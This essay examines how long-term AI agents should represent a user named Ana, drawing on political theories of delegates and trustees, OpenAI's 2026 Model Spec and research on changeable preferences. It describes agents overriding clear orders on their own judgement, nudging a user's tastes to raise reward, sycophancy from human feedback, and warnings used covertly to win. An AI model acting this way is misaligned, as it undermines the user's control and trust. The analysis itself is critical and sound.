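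The argument about timing applies to Ana's agent. If she tells it in January to renew her insurance, she doesn't yet know that the insurer will raise the price by half in June. But the agent can message Ana in seconds, whereas news took a day or more to travel between London and Bristol in 1774. So the argument supports using the agent's own judgement mainly when the agent can't reach her, or when the decisions are too many or too technical for her to go through.

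The argument about the nation supports the opposite conclusion, because Ana's agent acts for her alone, much like one of Burke's ambassadors. Burke also conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. Much of Ana's life is a matter of will, such as whether she should stay near the river or near the castle in Lisbon. But what she wants has no bearing on whether two of her medicines interact dangerously. Burke's reasoning therefore gives the agent's judgement more weight on the medicines than on the hotel, however long the agent has served.

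The case for the delegate model starts from doubts about representatives, who may be mistaken or may serve a faction, a group that pursues its own interest at other people's expense. James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, warned in the Federalist Papers that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* concludes from Madison's argument that the preferences of the represented can partly protect them against faction. Voters can also check delegates more easily, because they can compare a vote with what they asked for but can't see whether it reflected honest judgement.

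The provider is the nearest thing to a faction in Ana's case, because it may earn more from some of her choices than from others. If the agent may depart from her words whenever that seems to be in her interest, the provider has more opportunity to favour itself. The delegate model's weakness is that Ana's wishes may be based on a mistake, and on many matters she has no wishes at all.

### Pitkin's standard and Rehfeld's three distinctions

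The political theorist Hanna Pitkin tried to keep what was right in both positions. Her book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still a common starting point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry *Political Representation*. She distinguished representatives who resemble a group, or stand for it as a symbol, from those who act for it. She argued that those who act for people should pursue those people's interests while being responsive to them. Both the representative and the people represented can judge for themselves, so they will sometimes disagree. A representative who is persistently at odds with people's wishes owes them a justification based on the people's interests.

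Only the ten-year agent can be persistently at odds with Ana, because the Lisbon agent makes just one booking. Suppose the ten-year agent has talked her out of seven of the last ten trips she wanted to take. Each conversation may have been reasonable, but the agent should still explain why her wishes and her interests differ so often. It has this duty only because its appointment continues, and nobody could find a breach by examining a single task.

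Rehfeld (2009) argues in *Representation Rethought* that the choice between delegates and trustees combines three questions: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement determines what would serve that good, and how responsive the representative is to sanctions such as losing an election. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight types of representative. For instance, a representative might serve only Bristol, as a delegate would, but rely on her own judgement about what Bristol needs.

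| | Burke's ideal member of Parliament | Ana's hotel agent | Ana's ten-year agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose good?** | The whole nation's | Ana's | Ana's |
| **Whose judgement?** | His own | Hers on city and price, the agent's on which rooms to consider | Hers where she has given clear instructions, the agent's on much of the rest |
| **How responsive to sanctions?** | Hardly at all | The provider may lose a customer | The provider may lose a customer, but leaving is harder for her |

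Given these distinctions, Ana's agents differ mainly in how much they have to judge for themselves. Both should aim for what is good for her, within limits that protect other people, and the provider's interests could interfere with either.

Responsiveness to sanctions works differently in a program than in a politician, because a program has no career to protect from dismissal. The provider does care about losing customers, and it may train the program to keep them. That training could produce an agent that responds very strongly to Ana's approval and wins it by flattering her, which Burke, at the end of his speech, told the voters of Bristol they didn't want from a representative.

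### Choosing a representative and controlling one

A representative first needs authorisation, the process that gives someone the right to act for others. In politics this is usually an election. Accountability comes afterwards. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of the term: that representatives must explain what they have done, or that voters can punish them for it.

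Edmund Burke had gone against the wishes of Bristol's voters on several issues, and by the election of 1780 he clearly couldn't win there. He withdrew and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, according to the editor's note in *Mr. Edmund Burke’s Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. The editor thinks Burke may well have been right on those issues, in which case the voters were punishing good judgement.

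*A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2008) contrasts two ways of getting representatives to do what people want. Under a sanctions model, constituents assume that a representative's interests conflict with theirs, so they monitor her and reward or punish her. Under a selection model, they choose someone who already shares their aims and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, so she should need little monitoring. Mansbridge accepts that real systems mix the two, and in later work she recommends relying mainly on selection, with sanctions at the periphery.

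She argues that selection is efficient when future decisions are unpredictable, the agent is hard to monitor and the work requires flexibility. The ten-year appointment fits these conditions well, but the hotel booking meets hardly any of them, because Ana can check the room in two minutes and, if it is bad, use another service next time.

But selection works only if the representative's aims stay much the same afterwards. A provider may replace the model behind Ana's agent several times during the appointment, and a model's good record is weaker evidence about its successor than about itself. Ana would have to choose again after every major update, and she lacks the time and the tests for that. An independent body could test new versions for many users, although it couldn't test how each version would handle Ana's affairs.

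The selection model still requires representatives to explain themselves. In what Mansbridge calls narrative accountability, only the representative gives explanations, as when the US Supreme Court publishes its opinions. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask and answer questions to find out whether they still agree and whether their reasons for agreeing have changed. Ana and her ten-year agent might go through its decisions every three months, and she could tell it which ones she would have made differently. Reviewing the hotel task this way would take longer than the task itself. The value of any such review would also depend on the agent's explanations being accurate, which is hard to establish for a language model.

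### One constituent and no opposition

Politicians need to use judgement partly because each represents thousands of people who disagree with one another and can't all be asked before every vote. Ana is her agent's only constituent and can often answer a question herself, which favours the delegate model. But she may also be the only person who could notice her agent's mistakes, whereas thousands of voters may notice a politician's.

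Politicians also have to defend their records in public. Journalists report their votes, and rival candidates look for the worst ones. Ana's dealings with her agent are private, so no competing company can read its records and tell her that she has overpaid for insurance since year three. She could let a second agent review the records once a year, but that would give another company access to her bank statements and medical letters. Her agent also faces no elections, so its appointment continues until she ends it.

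Elected representatives also have nothing quite like a provider. A political party can threaten to expel a member, but it can't give the same opinions to millions of representatives at once. OpenAI gave a similar reason in March 2026 for having its models follow a chain of command instead of pursuing the company's goal of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. If the models used the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". When one member of Parliament ignores the voters, hundreds of colleagues may judge the matter differently, but if a widely used model ignores its users, its mistakes will tend to be in the same direction.

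### Language models as delegates and trustees

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, measured how a language model's decisions change when it moves from one role to the other. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and their smaller counterparts, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, then each voted on policy proposals on behalf of each person. Experts have no settled view on some proposals, such as increasing immigration or raising the minimum wage. Other proposals concerned five topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. Each proposal also had a reworded version in which "yes" meant the opposite.

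As a delegate, a model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve the person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. Fulay and colleagues combined the six scores for each option with a standard formula for discounting the future:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for years 25 to 30, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The option with the higher total gets the vote. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 70 in every later one, while "no" scores 60 throughout. If α is 1, all periods count equally and "yes" wins by 390 to 360. If α is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before, and "no" wins by about 118 to 108.

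In a simpler version, the models gave each option one short-term and one long-term score, and the total was

U(α) = αu(short) + (1 − α)u(long).

In this formula a high α favours the short term.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model, without giving it a biography, whether it would support each proposal, and treated the answer as the model's default. On the contested proposals, trustee votes that gave heavy weight to the long term were usually closer to this default than delegate votes were.

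| Votes matching the model's default on contested proposals | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
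| Incomes over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

The defaults tended to be liberal, so Republican profiles had the furthest to move. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. But Claude Sonnet's trustee votes moved away from its default on the minimum wage and on considering race and gender in hiring and admissions.

Trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion on issues where experts agree. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and the Republican profiles' agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which agreed with experts less often on average as a trustee, mainly because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

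Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions on well-understood issues but bring in more of the model's bias on contested ones. The models' existing opinions could explain both results. Every model's default view matched the experts' view on the well-understood issues, so a model that ignored the person's biography and voted for its own view would also have agreed with the experts. To distinguish good judgement about someone's welfare from a model's existing opinions, researchers would need cases where the default view is wrong.

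The synthetic voters limit the findings further. The biographies don't describe real people, so nobody can check whether a delegate predicted a vote correctly, whether a trustee's vote would have left anyone better off, or whether people would accept a trustee once they understood how it worked. GPT-4o may also have written Republican characters who were more alike than real Republicans are, which would exaggerate the gap between the roles. Finally, the votes concerned American public policy, while most of Ana's decisions are private.

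Even so, the experiment suggests a risk for decisions like the loan to Ana's brother. To estimate her long-term interests, an agent has to weigh family loyalty against savings. If it uses the model's default weighting, it may give similar advice to every customer who has a brother in debt. Fulay and colleagues warn that a widespread move towards trustee-like AI could concentrate decision-making power among the providers.

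The cardiology appointment is different because medical evidence gives the agent a firmer basis for its judgement. The agent could rely more on its own judgement where the relevant knowledge is good, and stay closer to Ana's wishes on questions of value. But it would have to decide for itself which questions are which, and a model with a strong default might treat a contested question as settled.

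### Equivalent outcomes

The delegates in that experiment received no instructions. They only predicted what someone would choose, which is a different kind of delegation from following instructions. Ana's hotel agent has her words to follow, but her ten-year agent will often have only a prediction of what she would choose.

A group at Google DeepMind proposed a standard for such predictions. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that a representative doesn't have to copy a person exactly, since some differences in wording have no effect. Judging each reply separately would also miss small errors that grow over several exchanges. They therefore compare final outcomes. Their measure is the largest value of

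L(E[Q(ω) | person], E[Q(ω) | representative])

across every process in which the representative might take part and every relevant way of scoring the result. Here ω is the outcome, Q is its score, E is the expected value, and L measures the difference between the two expected scores. A smaller result means better representation.

For Ana's hotel agent, the process is a booking, and the agent's wording hardly affects the result. The ten-year agent also writes to her landlord, her clinic and her mother, and a curt sentence that makes no difference on a booking form might upset her mother. Because the measure takes the worst case, adding another kind of interaction can make the standard harder to meet but never easier.

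Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of 1,662 discussions involving 2,290 people in the UK. In each, three to five people wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models on some of these critiques, then had them write critiques for people outside the training data. When the trained models' critiques replaced one person's or the whole group's, those participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Critiques from models without this training lowered it significantly.

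In one discussion, a participant accepted some kind of wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger trained model included the same objection in its critique of the draft. The smaller one wrote only that the draft captured the nuances of the issue well.

The models had an easier job than Ana's agent would. They wrote only the critiques, after the real people had given their opinions on the same question. The researchers used another model to estimate whether participants would agree with the result, instead of asking them. The mediator also tended to disregard unusual critiques, so even a poor replacement for one person's critique often made little difference. Jarrett and colleagues intend such representatives for simulations and say they aren't advocating them as substitutes for human accountability.

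Suppose Ana's agent gets 60 euros a month off her rent when she would have accepted the landlord's first offer. Oddly, their standard would also count this as representing her less accurately, because the outcome differs from the one she would have reached. That is reasonable in a simulation, but Ana may have appointed the agent partly because it negotiates better than she does. She needs a standard that counts improvements as successes, and then someone has to judge what is an improvement.

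### When disobedience pays

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when a machine can help someone by departing from her orders. In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. "Robot" here means any autonomous system. Both want what is best for the person, but only she knows what she cares about, and the robot has to infer it from her orders. An action's value to her is

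R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d.

Each φ is a feature of the action, such as a hotel's price or distance from the centre, and each θ is the weight she gives that feature. She makes mistakes, but the better an action is for her, the more likely she is to order it.

The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the expected gain from what it does over what she ordered:

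Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(person's order)].

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which makes the best possible use of the evidence about a person's preferences does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys her. It does better over time unless she is perfectly rational, but to do better it must sometimes disobey.

The robot becomes less obedient as it learns. Early on, it has little evidence about the person beyond her current order, so it has little basis for choosing anything else. After many orders, it can distinguish her mistakes from her real preferences, and eventually it follows only the orders that are best for her. If she makes many mistakes, the robot learns more slowly but can help her more in the end.

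These results depend on a correct model of the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model with irrelevant extra features and others one with features missing. The robots with extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually reached the full advantage. Those with missing features obeyed too little, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that always followed orders.

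For example, suppose Ana's agent models her hotel choices by price, location and noise. Her aunt is in a clinic far from the centre, so Ana tells the agent to book an expensive room next door, on a noisy road. No sensible weights on those three features would make this her best choice, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and books her somewhere cheaper, quieter and more central.

Milli and colleagues propose that a robot start with a period of obedience, which lasts ten orders in their simulation, and use it to test its model of the person's preferences. For each order, the robot checks whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. If the check often fails, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently when to follow orders in the long term, but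 to err towards obedience in the meantime.

### An agent with years of data

A hotel agent that receives one order never gets beyond the initial period of obedience. The ten-year agent will have thousands of orders to learn from. Under the model's assumptions that Ana's preferences never change and that she keeps giving orders, this seems to imply that the agent should obey her less each year. If her preferences do change, her orders in year two become a worse guide to her wishes by year nine. And once she delegates most decisions, the agent gets less new evidence, much of it her reactions to options that the agent chose to show her.

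More data also doesn't add a feature that an agent's model of a person lacks. If the model leaves out Ana's wish to be near her family, the agent could study a thousand of her bookings and become more confident in the wrong explanation of them. Years of data should therefore make the agent more willing to disobey her only if it has good evidence, beyond its own confidence, that its model of her is complete.

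Milli and colleagues let the robot obey or disobey but not ask, and being able to ask greatly changes when an agent should override an order. Suppose that obeying an order Ana would regret costs her 20 euros, and that overriding an order she meant costs her 60, because she may not find out in time. If the agent can't ask, it should override an order only when the chance that she is mistaken is above 75%. Suppose instead that it can ask, and that a question takes one euro's worth of her time and always gets a correct answer. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of a mistake is between 5% and about 98%, and override her without asking only above that range.

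On these figures, ten years of data mostly help the agent decide when to ask. A well-informed agent can avoid hundreds of unnecessary questions and fill in details that Ana didn't mention, such as her preference for an aisle seat. But even an agent that knows her very well will rarely have good reason to ignore a clear instruction if it can reach her.

### OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI takes a similar position in the latest version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. To be faithful to human intent, models should serve what people value and should usually treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. OpenAI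 also wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

OpenAI's Model Spec rejects the extremes of both the delegate and the trustee models. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that an AI which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases that users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. In one example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The AI can raise this and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises the position as warning people when they are being foolish but letting them go ahead.

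For the cardiology appointment, this would mean that the agent reminds Ana she has put it off twice, tells her what the doctor's letters say, and cancels if she still wants to. Its estimate of her long-term interests gives it a reason to speak up, whereas the trustees in Fulay and colleagues' experiment used such estimates to decide how to vote. In Milli and colleagues' terms, OpenAI gives up some of the benefits of disobedience to protect against the agent's model of the user being wrong.

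Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that models should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. If Ana has chosen small, quiet hotels for eight years and now asks for a large one beside a nightclub, her history might justify checking with her, but not choosing a different hotel.

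Ana's instructions still aren't final, because OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledged current models don't yet fully follow the updated Spec. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

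Ana's brother asks for the loan while she is in hospital, and her instructions don't cover it. The ten-year appointment will produce many such cases. The agent can at least tell him that it can't reach her and ask when he needs the money. If he can wait a week, the agent doesn't have to settle the matter using her old words or its own judgement. If he can't, it has to rely on what it knows of her.

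Warnings can also become a way of overriding someone. An agent that knows which arguments Ana gives in to could get its way on most matters while formally leaving every decision to her. This might not be visible in a single conversation, but a year of records could show how often she changed her mind after a warning and whether she was later glad she had.

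## Whose wishes count when the person changes over the years?

Ana's hotel agent books a room within minutes for a stay perhaps a month away. She might cancel the trip before then, but her taste in hotels is unlikely to change. Over ten years, though, she may stop eating meat, fall out with her brother, or decide that living near her mother matters more than saving money. The longer an agent represents her, the more often it has to decide which of her wishes to follow.

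Ana can change in three ways, and each causes a different problem. She may change on her own, and the agent then has to notice. The agent may change her through what it shows her and how it responds. Or she may lose the capacity to decide, for example through dementia, so the agent can no longer settle questions by asking her.

### Keeping up with a person who changes

Writers on alignment sometimes distinguish static alignment from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system keeps the goals it had at the start, while a dynamically aligned one updates its goals as people's wishes change. "Do what Ana wants" could mean what she wanted on the day she appointed the agent, or what she wants when the agent acts. In the hotel case, the agent books the same room under either reading.

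Dynamic alignment is the better default over ten years, and it fits the legal rule that an agent should read old instructions in light of what the principal wants now. But the agent has to keep gathering information about Ana and distinguish a change of mind from a passing mood. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. A purely dynamic assistant would order the food, which would make her first instruction pointless.

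A more ordinary problem is that the agent's profile of a person goes out of date. If a tenth of the facts that are still true in Ana's profile become false each year and nobody corrects them, only 59% of the original profile is true after five years. She will soon notice a wrong address, but she may never notice an outdated entry saying that she wants to avoid her sister.

ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI's dots start from, is one example of how a provider handles changes in a user's life. When the feature launched in April 2024, ChatGPT saved facts during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user telling it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Those notes tended to go out of date. In OpenAI's example, a user who has returned home asks for a late takeaway and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that writes memories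 from past conversations without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, which also revises memories as time passes. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that in OpenAI's tests, the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for taking a user's preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On questions where the passage of time affects the right answer, the rate rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

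These are large improvements, but the system still fails about a quarter of the tests that involve time. A chatbot with an outdated memory recommends restaurants in the wrong city, but an agent with the same memory might pay for a nonrefundable room there. Travel plans are also an easy case because a trip ends on a known date. Ana's wish to stay on good terms with her brother has no end date, and the agent may see only that she has stopped answering his letters.

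Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again. But OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not include everything, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. The article adds that a user can quickly delete a wrong fact she stated herself, but will struggle to spot a wrong assumption the system made about her. Suppose Ana's agent concludes in year three that she is careless with money, and describes every investment to her more gloomily from then on. If the summary leaves out that conclusion, Ana can't find it there and correct it.

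An agent that writes in someone's name can also become less like her while she stays the same. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), a paper on AI systems that model a particular person's mind, describes a hypothetical "productivity twin" that handles routine work for a woman called Maya. Her colleagues start to treat it as Maya, but it accepts deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have put bluntly. If such a system also learns from the messages it has sent, those softened messages become part of its evidence about what Maya is like.

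### When the agent changes the person

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of preferences that change and that an AI system can influence. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects a reward at each step. The usual version has one fixed reward function, which scores every step. Theirs, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

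- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person, which cover her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- A, the actions the agent can take;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person gives that step when she is in cognitive state θ.

The important change is in T, because the agent's action can now alter the person who does the scoring. Two versions of that person may also score the same step differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to every possible version of the person.

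The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob now never wants to see them, even if he later comes to believe them. If he did come to believe them, he would always want to see them. He scores being shown them at −100 at first, and at +100 for each step once he believes. An agent that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

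Ana's holidays are a milder case. Suppose she likes small, quiet places and rates a holiday in one at 6 points every year. The agent could instead nudge her towards large resorts. She rates the first resort holiday at 5 points. By the second year she has come to like resorts and rates the holiday at 9, although by her old tastes it would be worth only 2.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
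| **Leave her tastes alone** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Nudge her, scored by her tastes at the time** | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| **Nudge her, scored by her initial tastes** | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Nudging scores 14 to the alternative's 12 if each year is judged by Ana's tastes at the time, but 7 to 12 if every year is judged by her initial tastes. She is satisfied at the end under either policy, so asking her then whether she is happy with the agent wouldn't reveal which one it had followed.

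Whether the agent nudges her depends on how long the appointment lasts. An agent that looks only one year ahead compares 5 for nudging with 6 for leaving her alone, and leaves her alone. If the second-year scores continue for the rest of a ten-year appointment, nudging scores 86 against 60 by her current tastes, but 23 against 60 by her initial ones. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases in which an agent can change a person permanently. If the change raises the average score she can give in the long run, an agent that maximises her scores at the time will influence her, provided it plans far enough ahead.

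Shorter planning isn't a complete remedy. Clickbait gets clicks now but erodes readers' trust in the website later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. A short horizon also rules out much of what Ana wants from a ten-year agent, such as saving for her retirement.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could pursue when preferences change. The table applies them to Ana's holidays, assuming her tastes would have stayed the same without the nudge.

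| Objective | Whose scores count | Choice for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | Hers at each moment | Nudge | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
| **Final reward** | Hers at the end, applied to the whole period | Nudge, if her new tastes give year 1 more than 3 points | Ignores her earlier objections entirely |
| **Initial reward** | Hers at the start | Leave alone | Can lock her into old wishes |
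| **Natural shifts reward** | Those she would have had without the agent | Leave alone | Gives up on helping her improve on that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | Hers at each moment, but the agent may not alter how she changes | Leave alone | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| **Myopic reward** | Hers now, with no thought for later | Leave alone | Less capable, and still open to influence that pays at once |
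| **Privileged reward** | One version of her that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick it |
| **ParetoUD** | Every version of her, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

They find that every objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Initial reward looks safest for Ana, but another of their examples shows how it can fail. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves his initial wishes pushes him into poetry. He comes to hate it, but the assistant keeps him at it because the younger Derek would have approved. Initial reward can also produce the influence it seems to rule out, since satisfying someone's initial wishes may require turning them into a different person.

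Some existing systems optimise for something close to the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks come close to optimising real-time reward. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback comes close to optimising final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them.

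The arithmetic doesn't show which Ana is right. If the nudge had been towards swimming, which her doctor had recommended for years, most people would side with the later Ana, even though every number could be the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, and conclude that the right objective sometimes can't be determined from the formal structure.

Their examples are deliberately small, and they assume the agent knows the person's preferences and how these will change. Several of the objectives also need a baseline of what the person would have been like without the agent. That baseline is easy to imagine after one booking. But by year eight, the agent has influenced which friends Ana sees and which letters she answers, and nobody can say what she would have become without it.

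The model also cannot directly represent a person's wishes about her own wishes. Ana might ask the agent to help her enjoy exercise, which is a request to be changed. Such requests could distinguish welcome influence from other influence, but they would cover only changes she had thought of. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends and relatives who change, even without a theory of how to do it.

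### Evidence from weeks of daily use

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured one such change in two experiments. People chose whether to talk about an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner they had first chosen.

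A longer trial, run with OpenAI, followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal matters with an AI and, separately, whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

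| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| **Any topic** | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| **Non-personal** | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| **Everyone** | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

All three groups used the same product for the same month, so length of use can't explain the difference between them, but the topics they discussed mattered. Ana could book hotels through an agent every week for years without this kind of shift, but her ten-year agent also handles letters from her family and doctors.

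It is harder to say whether the shift was bad for anyone. After the five-minute chats, people rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, so some may simply have corrected a mistaken belief. Carroll and colleagues' model treats beliefs as part of a person's cognitive state, so it counts both learning and manipulation as influence. In the month-long trial, people whose AI more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards. This is only a correlation, and people already drawn to the AI may have confided in it more. But a provider that trained its agent to keep users coming back would have an incentive to encourage such validation.

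Shi and colleagues relied on what people said they would choose, and didn't track whom those people actually turned to. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, mostly because of missed tasks and surveys.

Evidence on dependence is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews a five-week study in which active users became more attached to a chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to like spending time with other people more. It also covers an earlier analysis of the 28-day ChatGPT trial, in which people who talked to the chatbot for longer tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend on it more emotionally. The researchers didn't assign how long people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations.

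*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start had roughly twice the odds of still using one at follow-up, but using a chatbot for companionship or confiding in it made no significant difference to those odds. None of this research involved an agent that also pays someone's bills, and none lasted close to ten years.

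### When Ana can no longer decide

Suppose Ana develops dementia in year seven and her agent keeps its authority. Medical ethics has two main standards for deciding on behalf of someone in her position. Under substituted judgement, the agent should decide as she would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this into the question of what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if she had capacity, and the moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. Under the best interests standard, the agent should do what is best for her overall. The law on powers of attorney combines the two by putting her known expectations first.

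The standards can lead to different decisions in the same case. Ana may have said all her life that she would hate a care home, yet become lonely and frightened in her flat. A representative applying substituted judgement would probably keep her in the flat, but one applying best interests would probably move her to a care home.

Even substituted judgement leaves open which Ana the agent should have in mind. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, pointed out that we can consider a person with dementia as she is now or in light of her entire life, and that these views may conflict about what is good for her. He later discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in no apparent order, and the medical student who met her thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine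 that Margo had earlier signed an advance directive (instructions for her future care) refusing life-saving treatment if she became demented, and that she then fell ill with something a doctor could easily treat.

Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the directive. Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of a game of golf, from critical interests, which make a person's life as a whole worse if they go unmet. He generally ranked critical interests higher. Margo's contentment is an experiential interest, while her wish not to end her life in dementia is a critical one. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, Dworkin answered the charge that letting a happy woman die is cruel by saying that ignoring her directive would be crueller.

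The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argued that carers should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dementia Disability and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) justified limits on directives by the weaknesses of advance decisions and society's duties to people living with disabilities. One such weakness is that Ana, at forty-five, can only guess what dementia would be like for her, and she may picture the frightening early stage rather than the later one.

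Jaworska takes a third position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputing Dworkin's premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Someone who can't manage her money may still care deeply about seeing her grandchildren or being useful to others. If so, her present wishes deserve respect for the same reason as her old ones, not only because granting them makes her comfortable.

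Most of what Ana's agent does doesn't require it to choose between these views. Her life plan hardly affects what she eats on Tuesday, so the agent can go by what pleases her now. Sometimes an option, such as paying for help at home, suits both the earlier and the later Ana, and the agent should look for it. But the agent can't compromise between giving Margo antibiotics and withholding them. There, Dresser's position seems safer for an AI agent, because a mistaken decision to treat can usually be reconsidered, but a mistaken decision to withhold treatment may be irreversible. Dworkin could fairly reply that this caution always favours the later self, which is what Margo wrote her directive to prevent.

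### Instructions that bind a later self

Alice's order to refuse her fast food is also an advance instruction, but she still has capacity when she tries to withdraw it. Under agency law, the principal's new instruction prevails. Ana could protect herself in a milder way by telling the agent to wait two days before sending her brother more than 500 euros, even if she later tells it to hurry. The delay gives her earlier judgement some weight but leaves the final decision with her.

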